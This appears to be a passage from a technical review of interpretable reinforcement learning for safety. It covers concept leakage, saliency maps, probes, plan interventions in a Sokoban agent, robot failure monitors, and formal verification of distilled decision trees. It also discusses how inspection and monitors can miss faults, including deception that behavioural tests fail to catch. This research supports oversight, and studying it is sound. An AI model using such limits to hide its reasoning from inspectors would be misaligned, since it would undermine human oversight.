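A decision-relevant set can still be the wrong set for a safety check, because DRS ranks concepts by their effect on reward. If an agent loses no reward by knocking over a vase on its way to the door, the concept "is there a vase in the way?" changes no Q-value, and the ranking gives no reason to keep it. Without that concept, nobody can state a rule about vases. DRS also can't distinguish two concepts that agree in every state the existing policy visited, since they separate the same pairs. Designers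 who worry about a particular harm must themselves add the concepts that describe it.

### When the extractor is wrong

Raman and colleagues assume that an extractor gives the right answer with probability δ and that its errors are independent. If two states really differ in a concept, the extractor's answers still differ when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$$

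At 95% accuracy this is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. At 85%, the accuracy for some of the velocity concepts in CartPole, it is 0.745. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, measured a mean of 91.9% on robot data, which would give 0.851. (Later experiments with extractors come in their own section.)

Even when the extractor gives two states different values, those values may be wrong. With probability 0.0025 it swaps the two answers, so the agent treats each state as the other. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of concepts. If the extractor is 95% accurate on each of eleven concepts and its errors are independent, it gets all eleven right in only 57% of states.

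A variant called DRS-log uses the formula to favour sets in which several concepts separate the same important pair. With one concept at 95% accuracy, the pair looks alike with probability 0.095, and with two the probability falls to 0.009. The calculation assumes that the concepts' errors are independent, which seems optimistic for images. An extractor that mistakes another object for the ball will get the ball's height, speed and distance from the paddle wrong together.

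If errors can fall in the worst possible places, no choice of concepts helps. To prove this, Raman and colleagues take the two states with the largest Q-distance. For each chosen concept on which the states differ, they flip the answer in one of the two. The states then look identical, so ε is as large as it can be. This takes only one wrong state per concept, so an extractor can be right in 99.99% of states and still miss the distinction that matters most. No adversary places ordinary errors, but they can still occur in dangerous states, and there are few training images of rare dangers.

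### Information the name does not mention

An extractor usually outputs a probability instead of a yes or no. In Pong, it might output 0.71 for "ball above paddle" in one frame and 0.98 in another, and a reader would take both as "yes". If the number tends to be lower when the opponent is near the top of the screen, the policy can use it to respond to the opponent, even though none of the features is about the opponent. Researchers call this concept leakage. A predicted concept carries information that its name doesn't cover, so the policy acts on something the reader can't see.

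Most research on leakage concerns classification, where a model predicts a label for an image. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

Here y is the label, c the yes-or-no values of the concepts, ĉ the predicted probabilities and H the uncertainty about the label. Leakage is how much this uncertainty falls when someone who already knows the yes-or-no values also learns the probabilities. For a policy, y would be the action to take.

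*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage in models that graded X-rays for osteoarthritis from a single medical concept. A model that uses only what the concept's name describes should do no better than one given the concept's true value. Models given the true value had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Training the extractor and grader together gave an error between 0.44 and 0.50, so the extractor must have passed on information about the grade under the concept's name.

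Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training the two parts independently, with the grader learning from true concept values. A common compromise is sequential training, in which the extractor learns first, without seeing the task labels, and the grader then learns from the extractor's outputs. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this leaks too. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and used the concepts "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?" to predict whether each remaining digit was odd or even. The true answer to both questions was always no, so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it preserves some of the differences among the remaining digits.

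The policies that Raman and colleagues trained in 2026 could have the same problem. They trained their extractors first and gave the policies the unrounded outputs "to preserve information". In Pong, DRS did poorly with true concept values but was among the best methods with predicted ones. Raman and colleagues attribute this to the chosen concepts making better use of uncertainty, but leakage could produce the same pattern.

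Leakage is also hard to notice. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that it doesn't lower accuracy and that even an accurate concept can leak. In its example, a model that should predict whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy above that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. A simulator can supply the true concept values, so designers could run a similar check on a policy by comparing returns.

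### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each probability to yes or no, but this doesn't fully work. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes it as an ad hoc limit on information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

Leakage gets worse when the concept set lacks something the task requires. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task in which the label depends on whether at least two of three independent quantities are positive, but they named only two of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model given the true answers for those two scored 0.875. A jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two named outputs also carried information about the third quantity. Leaving out a decision-relevant concept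 may therefore reduce an agent's reward only slightly while making its remaining concepts misleading.

Some designers add an unnamed channel, often called a residual, to carry information the named concepts lack. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists several such designs as remedies for leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues added such a channel in their toy task, it did not reliably pick up the missing quantity and sometimes carried information about the named ones. Removing correlations between the channels helps only partly, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) gives the same warning about its own methods. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalised the information that concepts keep about the image while preserving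 what they reveal about the label. It reports much less leakage across six model types and three image data sets.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should accept some leakage because real concept sets are usually incomplete. In a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers was right 73.31% of the time, compared with 47.61% for a model without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the unnamed numbers hold the information the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the part a person can correct. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained the model to predict well when every concept has its true value. The five most heavily weighted inputs for each species then largely matched those of the model without leakage.

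This is a good argument when the goal is accurate predictions with partial explanations. It is much weaker for verification, because establishing what a policy will never do also requires accounting for the 500 unnamed numbers.

Correcting a concept in such a model can also make its predictions worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the second of these conditions holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. This could happen in a Pong agent if the extractor tends to report the ball too low and the policy has learned to compensate using an unnamed number. If a person corrects the ball's height but leaves that number unchanged, the policy still compensates for an error that is no longer there.

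In tests on bird photographs with 50 concepts, Verghese and colleagues used the training method that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. Correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders of correction they sampled, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Penalising such steps during training reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, but it occurs partway through the corrections, where a person with limited time would stop.

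In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained two defenders to keep two attackers from a goal in a game of tag. With three named concepts (whether an opponent is in range, the attackers' strategy and which opponent to chase), the defenders won 23% of games. Adding a channel of 23 unnamed numbers raised this to 51%, though the training runs varied widely. When the missing quantities, the opponents' positions and orientations, were added as named concepts instead, the defenders won 83% without any unnamed channel. The study did not measure leakage inside the named concepts.

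Zabounidis and colleagues then moved the policies to real robots and played 20 games per setting. Correcting the concepts raised the fully named policy's win rate from 25% to 95%, but lowered that of the policy with the unnamed channel from 10% to zero. This comparison doesn't isolate the channel's effect, because only the fully named policy had positions and orientations to correct, and those mattered most. Partial corrections again had unpredictable effects. Correcting positions and orientations alone gave the fully named policy a win rate of 80%, but correcting range and target as well lowered it to 60%, a difference of only four games. They attribute this drop partly to the extra corrections making the policy's predictions of the attackers' strategy less accurate.

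## What inspection of trained networks finds

Instead of choosing an agent's features in advance, designers can train it on raw input and then look for human concepts inside the network. Some methods mark the parts of the screen that affect a decision, and others sort or decode the latent representation. The most convincing studies also change what the network represents and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

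### How a saliency map is made

One common kind of saliency map, which Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measures what happens when part of the screen goes out of focus. They blur a small round patch of the frame I, centred on pixel (i, j), to get a second frame I′. The policy network processes both frames, and they compare the scores π_u that it gives to the possible actions before it converts those scores into probabilities:

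$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Suppose a Pong policy gives "up", "down" and "stay" the scores (2, 0, 1), and blurring the ball changes them to (1, 1, 1). The saliency of the ball is then ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Blurring an empty corner changes nothing, so its saliency is 0. Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives the saliency map.

Saliency can be high even where the policy doesn't change. If blurring a patch raises all three action scores by 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. Greydanus and colleagues used the scores because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

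Researchers tested the maps on a shortcut they had planted. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves in three Atari games, and added pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random pixels there instead. Both kinds of agent played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference.

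Thirty-one students then watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The number who picked the control agent as the more robust player rose from 11 to 18. Everyone saw the videos in the same order, so part of the gain may have come from a second viewing.

The maps were also useful for debugging. In Ms. Pac-Man, they suggested that weak agents were not tracking the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward and found that it included no penalty for being caught.

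### Testing the stories people draw from maps

The same maps invite stories that are harder to check. The Pong agent often won with a shot its opponent couldn't return, and just before this shot almost nothing on the map was bright except the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic. But their method blurs only the current frame, and the agent has a memory. It may have tracked the ball in earlier frames. (Later experiments on Pong, which have their own section, give a case where such maps misled people.)

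Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, counted how often researchers test explanations like this. Of 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents, making 46 claims in total. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could count against that.

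Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which concept is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow. Someone can then change the game and see whether the prediction holds. Blurring pixels produces pictures that the game itself would never display. Atrey and colleagues instead used a version of the Atari games that let them move objects and redraw the screen properly. They tested three stories about agents they had trained on two games:

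- **Aiming at tunnels.** Strong Breakout agents knock a tunnel through the bricks, and on one map the tunnel was bright. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. It dimmed when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, ball and paddle included, did not preserve the pattern either.
- **Using the score.** In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze it, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. All four changes lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, while the brightness of the score hardly changed.
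- **Watching nearby enemies.** Amidar's enemies seemed to grow brighter as they approached the player. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the correlation between distance and brightness was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but not for explaining it. The Amidar result supports this well. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, which is useful to know because the agent should be watching the enemies, but it didn't show how the agent used the score.

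The Breakout result is less conclusive, because Atrey and colleagues measured where the map was bright, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The study also covered only two games and one type of agent, too few to estimate how often such explanations are wrong.

### Whether similar states share a meaning

Another approach is to compare the latent representations of many frames. If the representations are similar whenever the agent is about to jump, the network may have something like a concept of jumping.

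Mnih and colleagues (2015) and Zahavy and colleagues (2016) found clusters in Atari agents using t-SNE, a method that draws similar lists of numbers as nearby points on a plane. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, point out that these clusters could not show whether the agents group moments by meaning or by appearance. Atari scenes are fixed, so two moments that mean the same thing usually also look the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore used Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels, in which two ledges can play the same role without looking alike.

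They added a module to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained the two together:

1. A small network turns each latent representation into a point on a plane. If p is the share of the total similarity that a pair of states accounts for in the latent representation, and q is its share on the plane, training minimises −Σ p log q over all pairs. This keeps similar states close together.
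2. The plane has eight reference points. Each state belongs to the cluster of the nearest one, and training moves that reference point towards the state.
3. The policy receives the number of the cluster as an extra input.

In Ninja, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom on the far right, people could describe the resulting clusters. One contained states in which the agent prepares to jump to a higher ledge, and another contained states in which the next ledge is level or lower. Fifteen raters watched clips from two of three games, grouped by cluster. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill was between 4.1 and 4.3. They were about as positive about the written descriptions. Zhang and colleagues report no ratings for clips grouped another way, such as by pixel similarity, so it's hard to say how much the clustering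 contributed.

The clusters also exposed a mistake. Zhang and colleagues had described one cluster as moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom. In one episode, the agent stayed in this cluster while it walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time with no mushroom in view. The researchers concluded that the wall on the right triggers the behaviour, although their description had suggested that the mushroom does.

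Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a little pressure during training can give an agent states that people can sort and describe, since the module had little effect on the agents' scores. Their evidence counts against their broader claim that deep reinforcement learning produces the clustering inherently. When they plotted the states of an ordinary PPO agent in CoinRun, another Procgen game, no clear clusters appeared, and they say that joint training with the module makes the clusters in the latent representation denser.

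Zhang and colleagues warn that the clusters become chaotic when a policy is far from optimal. This is a drawback for safety work, because faulty agents are often the ones people most need to inspect.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model, usually a weighted sum, that tests a network for a concept people have already named. Researchers train the probe to predict the concept from the network's latent representation, leaving the network unchanged.

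McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on a chess program that had learned only by playing against itself. The program had never seen a human game, so any human concepts inside it could not have come from imitating people. Each layer of its network outputs 16,384 numbers, which form a list z. For a concept with a numerical value, the probe is

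$$g(z) = w^\top z + b$$

and training chooses the weights w and the offset b. The concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, together with 116 that McGrath and colleagues wrote themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

A successful probe might be calculating the concept itself, since the board already contains everything needed to do so. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the board, and many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the board. A layer can't add information about the position, but it can rearrange the information so that a weighted sum is enough to read it. As a second control, they trained probes to predict random numbers.

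Many of the concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, and a second training run gave very similar results. The predictions tended to be incomplete, however, so AlphaZero's version of a concept differs somewhat from the human one.

None of this shows that AlphaZero chooses its moves using these concepts. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Suppose a lunar lander's network has the latent representation (3, −1, 5), for position, rate of turn and remaining fuel, and the next layer gives these the weights (1, 2, 0). A probe can read the fuel perfectly, but because fuel has a weight of 0, the score is 1 however much remains. A probe may even succeed when the network doesn't represent fuel, because if fuel always falls along with height in the recorded flights, the probe can predict fuel from height.

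Probes also detect only the concepts that researchers think to test for, and even finding every named concept in a network like AlphaZero would miss part of what it has learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search of AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and a comparison with human games indicated that it was new. Since there were no words for these concepts, they presented each one as chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters to study.

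### Changing the plan and watching the agent

Researchers can show that an agent uses a concept by changing how the agent represents it and checking whether behaviour changes in the expected way. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Citing Atrey and colleagues, they avoided saliency maps because these can depend on subjective interpretation.

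The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make the level unsolvable with a single bad push. It has no explicit model of the game with which to try out moves in advance. It sees a symbolic grid instead of pixels, so its inputs are already understandable to humans. The open question was whether it forms a plan inside its network.

Bush and colleagues defined two concepts for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either concept can also have the value "never". The correct values depend on what the agent does later in the episode, so a probe that can read them from the network is reading a prediction.

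The network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each layer of its memory. A probe with only 160 weights predicted both concepts from these numbers far better than a similar probe did from the grid. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute.

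To change the plan, they added the probe's weights w_k for a chosen direction, or for "never", to the numbers g for a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They tried this in levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one. They counted the attempt as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size instead.

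| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to the next, so the result for boxes in layer 1 is fairly weak. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent uses these representations to choose its moves, since most ways of disrupting a network wouldn't make it solve the puzzle by one particular, longer route.

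A person checking the agent might see a disastrous push coming by reading its plan. But the plans Bush and colleagues read out often had gaps, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. A reader can't tell from the arrows alone whether the agent's plan is incomplete or the probe has missed part of it. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in other agents and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

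### Recovering features from robot policies

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, applied this approach to three robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They do not describe these policies as trained by reward, so the results apply to reinforcement learning agents only by analogy.

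One study trained sparse autoencoders on the latent representations of three policies and named the resulting features from a list of concepts fixed in advance, such as "gripper closing next". A name counted only if, in episodes not used to choose it, the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active. In one of the policies, OpenVLA, some features passed this test even on a task held out from the method. No individual neuron did, and neither did any feature from an untrained copy of the network.

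This goes against an earlier result from Swann and colleagues (2026), who, according to Ahmed and colleagues, classed fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features as general and found that most responded only to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's method, which averaged each frame into a single list of numbers before looking for features and did not test the names it gave features on further episodes.

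Ahmed and colleagues then forced single features to stay strongly active while the simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 movement concepts.

A second policy, π0.5, moved the arm in the opposite direction when its feature for movement in one direction was forced on. The share of steps in the named direction fell from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still correct, because the feature predicts the movement, and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. The name would still mislead anyone who used the feature to steer the arm.

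The named features worked well for detecting failures in simulation. For π0.5, a monitor that used only these features caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. A monitor that used the whole latent representation caught 95% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful episodes.

Explaining the failures was much harder. The method can in principle distinguish a robot that misjudged where a bowl was from one that closed its gripper too early, which an observer can't do by watching. The written diagnoses named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a list of concepts that covered too few stages of the task. On a physical robot, the main monitors did not clearly beat chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt within about two seconds.

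### Readable by construction or recovered afterwards

Rudin and colleagues hold that models for high-stakes decisions should be interpretable by design, so that nobody has to rely on post-hoc explanations. McGrath and colleagues agree that interpretable models are important in high-stakes domains and acknowledge that post-hoc explanations, including their own, may be less faithful. But they add that the best-performing models may not be interpretable, and that sometimes the model to be explained already exists.

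Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal mechanisms of trained networks, have another reason to look for meanings after training, which is that it leaves the agent free to learn whatever works, including concepts nobody has named, like the chess concepts taught to the grandmasters. A concept bottleneck built from the vocabulary of human chess could not have represented those concepts, except by leakage. *Scaling Monosemanticity* and other work on language models, discussed later in this report, have given these researchers some confidence that the method extends to very large networks.

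Researchers disagree about how much inspecting trained networks helps with safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues for inspection because behavioural tests alone do not reliably catch failures such as deception. But it says it is unclear whether current inspection methods can catch the failures those tests miss, and it lists false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

Much of the dispute depends on what people want to verify. The Sokoban study shows that a probe followed by an intervention can work for checking whether an agent represents a particular danger and responds to it. Proving that an agent will never do something requires accounting for everything that influences its actions, and none of these studies comes close to that. Building agents to be readable has a clear advantage for such proofs, provided that the agent performs well enough and that its features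 contain only the information their names describe.

Inspection can help detect leakage, since the extractor is usually a neural network too. A designer who suspects that "ball above paddle" also carries information about the opponent can train a probe to recover that information from the feature's value, then change the value and see how the agent responds.

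## Formal proofs about policies and the named quantities they need

A formal proof about an agent begins with a statement of what the agent must do, precise enough for a program to check. For Pong, it might be "the paddle never misses a ball it can reach". Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wrote something close to this for a simplified version of the game. If the ball is at horizontal position x and height y, the centre of the paddle is at x_p and half its length is L, the agent has lost when

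$$y = 0 \ \text{ and } \ (x \le x_p - L \ \text{ or } \ x \ge x_p + L)$$

The property is that this never happens.

There is no known direct way to write this property over pixels, because the formula itself would have to find the ball and the paddle, which is an extractor's job. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker claim that safety properties are "inherently less straightforward" to define over images.

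The languages engineers use to state such properties have the same requirement. Linear temporal logic, for example, adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the logic's formulas combine simple yes-or-no facts about the state, and a labelling function lists which facts are true in each state. In one of their examples, an agent in an office building must never be in the conference room while the room is busy. Someone has to supply the function that determines whether the room is busy. If all the information about the room comes from a camera, that function is an extractor, whatever kind of policy the agent uses.

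A few properties can be stated without named quantities. One is local robustness, which means that an agent's action stays the same when every pixel changes by at most, say, two grey levels. But an agent that always moves up and loses every game is also perfectly robust in this sense.

### From a tree to a solver query

Suppose the ball is one step away from the bottom of the screen. Let d be how far it is to the right of the paddle's centre, and v how far it will move sideways during that step. The paddle can move 2 units left or right, or stay still, and it catches the ball if its centre ends up within 2 units of the ball. A small decision tree moves the paddle right if d > 1, moves it left if d < −1, and otherwise keeps it still.

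To check that this tree never misses a ball it can reach, write m for the paddle's move and d′ for the distance after the step. A solver then receives four groups of constraints:

- **The tree.** If d > 1 then m = 2, if d < −1 then m = −2, and if −1 ≤ d ≤ 1 then m = 0.
- **The environment.** d′ = d + v − m.
- **The assumptions.** The drift is between −1 and 1, and some move would catch the ball, which means −4 ≤ d + v ≤ 4.
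- **The violation.** d′ > 2 or d′ < −2.

The solver searches for numbers that satisfy all of these at once. If it finds some, they describe a situation in which the tree fails, called a counterexample. If it proves there are none, the property holds for all the infinitely many values of d and v that the assumptions allow. Such programs are called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers.

The tree passes here, and the proof is short enough to do by hand. When the paddle stays, d is between −1 and 1 and the drift changes it by at most 1, so the ball is still within 2 units. When the paddle moves right, d + v is above 0 and at most 4, so d′ is above −2 and at most 2. The same argument with the signs reversed covers moving left.

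If the drift can be as large as 1.5, the solver can return the counterexample d = 1 and v = 1.5. Because the tree does not use the ball's speed, it keeps the paddle still, and the ball ends up 2.5 units away. Moving right would have left the ball only 0.5 units away.

A property about a whole game needs a copy of these constraints for every step. Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) described the general translation in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*. Each path through the tree becomes a list of tests joined by "and", and all paths that end in the same action are joined by "or". The constraints for the policy therefore grow with the number of paths times the number of steps. Their agent was a taxi that collects passengers on a grid. After each pick-up, the passenger reappears at a random place. They left that place unconstrained, so the solver has to consider every possible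 place.

Neural networks can be translated in the same way, but each ReLU neuron splits the problem into two cases, one where its output is zero and one where it is positive. The taxi's network has 300 such neurons, which can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the solver timed out on a path of only two steps.

### VIPER

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that play as well as a neural network and are still small enough to verify. Their method, VIPER, is a form of distillation that works as follows:

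1. Train a neural network policy in the usual way. It acts as the teacher, and it also provides estimates of the Q-values.
2. Let the teacher play, and record the states it visits and the action it takes in each.
3. Draw a training sample from these records, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the return that the worst action would lose.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
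5. Let the tree play, add the states it reaches to the records together with the actions the teacher would have taken there, and return to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

Letting the tree play is important because its mistakes lead to states that the teacher never visits, and it needs to learn what to do there. VIPER takes this idea from an earlier algorithm, DAgger, but the weighting in step 3 is new. Suppose the ball is far away and the three actions have Q-values of 10, 10 and 9.9, so a mistake lowers the value by at most 0.1. In another state the ball is about to pass the paddle and the Q-values are 10, 2 and 2, so a mistake lowers the value by 8. VIPER draws the second state 80 times as often, so a small tree will use its few tests where mistakes do the most harm.

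Bastani and colleagues constructed an environment to show why copying the teacher in as many states as possible is the wrong goal. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in a single state and earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. (Qian and colleagues' LunarLander experiment, in which the imitation that agreed less with the network earned far more, is a less extreme case.)

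They also proved a bound for the weighted method. If J is the expected return with its sign reversed, T the number of steps in an episode and ε the average weighted error in training, then after enough rounds one of the learned policies π̂ very probably satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T\varepsilon + \tilde{O}(1)$$

where π* is the teacher and the last term does not grow with T except through logarithms. DAgger's bound multiplies the middle term by the largest loss that one wrong action can cause, which may itself grow with T. The proof requires a convex training loss, however, and decision trees don't have one, so it does not strictly apply to VIPER's trees.

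The weighting made the tree much smaller in a 2018 experiment on Atari Pong. VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967. VIPER needed only 127 nodes to score 20, so gaining the last point made the tree about six times as large. The 769-node tree has 384 tests, which is a lot for a person to read.

### What the solver proved about VIPER's trees

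The inputs to the Atari Pong tree were the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the agent's paddle. Bastani and colleagues extracted these from the screen images. For this tree, they checked only robustness, at five randomly chosen states. A tree's robustness at a state is the distance to the nearest region in which the tree picks a different action. In the small example above, robustness is 1.2 at d = 2.2, because the tree stops moving right at d = 1. Across the five Pong states, it ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

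Bastani and colleagues describe this policy as "provably robust", but their proofs cover the regions around five states and don't show that the paddle meets the ball. Proving that would have required a model of the dynamics, meaning how the ball bounces and how the opponent plays, and they had no such model for Atari Pong.

They therefore wrote a toy version in which they knew the dynamics exactly. The paddle is at the bottom, a wall replaces the opponent, and the ball bounces without losing speed. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball's vertical speed is always between 1 and 2 units per step. The game can go on forever, so the solver can't check every step. Bastani and colleagues instead proved that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps without the agent losing. The same result applies again after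 each return, so the agent never loses.

VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in test games, but the solver still found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. From this case, Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and they added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. After either this change or lengthening the paddle by one unit, the solver proved that the agent never loses.

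This is one of the clearest examples of named inputs leading all the way to a corrected agent. Testing had missed the fault, but the proof attempt revealed it, and people understood it well enough to repair it. The game is very small, however. The original network did not fail in the case the solver found, so distillation may have introduced the fault, although Bastani and colleagues note that the network could have other faults that nobody has found.

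For cart-pole, they proved two properties of two trees. The first tree had a single test and two actions, and kept the pole up while moving the cart to the right. Using a linear approximation of the physics, the solver proved that the pole stays close enough to upright for the first ten time steps.

The second property was stability, which means that the system settles at its goal if it starts close enough to it. The original network and the tree distilled from it both earned the maximum reward but were unstable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall too far. Bastani and colleagues had to distil another tree from a different teacher, a classical control method with stability guarantees. They then proved stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and that always decreases until the system reaches the goal, like the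 energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the physics and covers all starting states in which the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn are each within 0.03 of zero (about 1.7 degrees for the angle).

### Proofs about trees, networks and programs

A proof about a distilled tree does not apply to the network it imitates unless someone also proves how the two are related. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues wanted to keep the taxi's network in control and use the trees only to search for its faults. They used a solver to find paths with unusual behaviour, such as collecting a passenger who was not the closest, then ran each path on the network. The network also followed between 77% and 90% of these paths. With the same method, they found cases in which the taxi hit a wall or drove in a loop forever without collecting anyone,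 although many simulations had shown neither fault.

But when the solver finds no violation, the network may still have one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest a remedy but leave it to future work. The tree would return a set of actions, rather than just one, and the set would always include the network's choice. A proof that every action in the set is safe would then cover the network as well.

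Their trees also show that a solver can easily analyze a policy that people find hard to understand. In most of these searches, the model was a forest of five trees, each ten levels deep, that vote on the action. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues considered such models far too large for a human to reason about, and trained a separate tree of at most four levels to explain the taxi's choices to people.

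The designers also built controllers that are correct by construction, which means that the method can only produce controllers that satisfy a required property. In this case, the taxi had to visit a petrol station every 30 steps, and the controller otherwise followed the tree as closely as possible. It collected 122 passengers on average, compared with 147 for the tree alone and 159 for the network. There had been no petrol station in training, but the designers could add the requirement afterwards because locations had names.

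In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma and colleagues used short programs instead of trees to drive a car in a racing simulator. One program controls acceleration using only two of the 29 available sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. They proved that acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next whenever the engine speed has been nearly constant over the last six readings. They also proved limits on the size of the steering and acceleration commands, but concede that these limits are of little use here because the simulator already cuts off extreme commands.

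None of these proofs shows that the car stays on the track. Proving that would have required a model of how the car moves. The programs were slower than the network, taking about 62 seconds per lap instead of 54 on the easier track and 159 instead of 110 on the harder one. But they finished on all four tracks that were not used to train either policy, while the network crashed on all four.

### The state of the field in 2026

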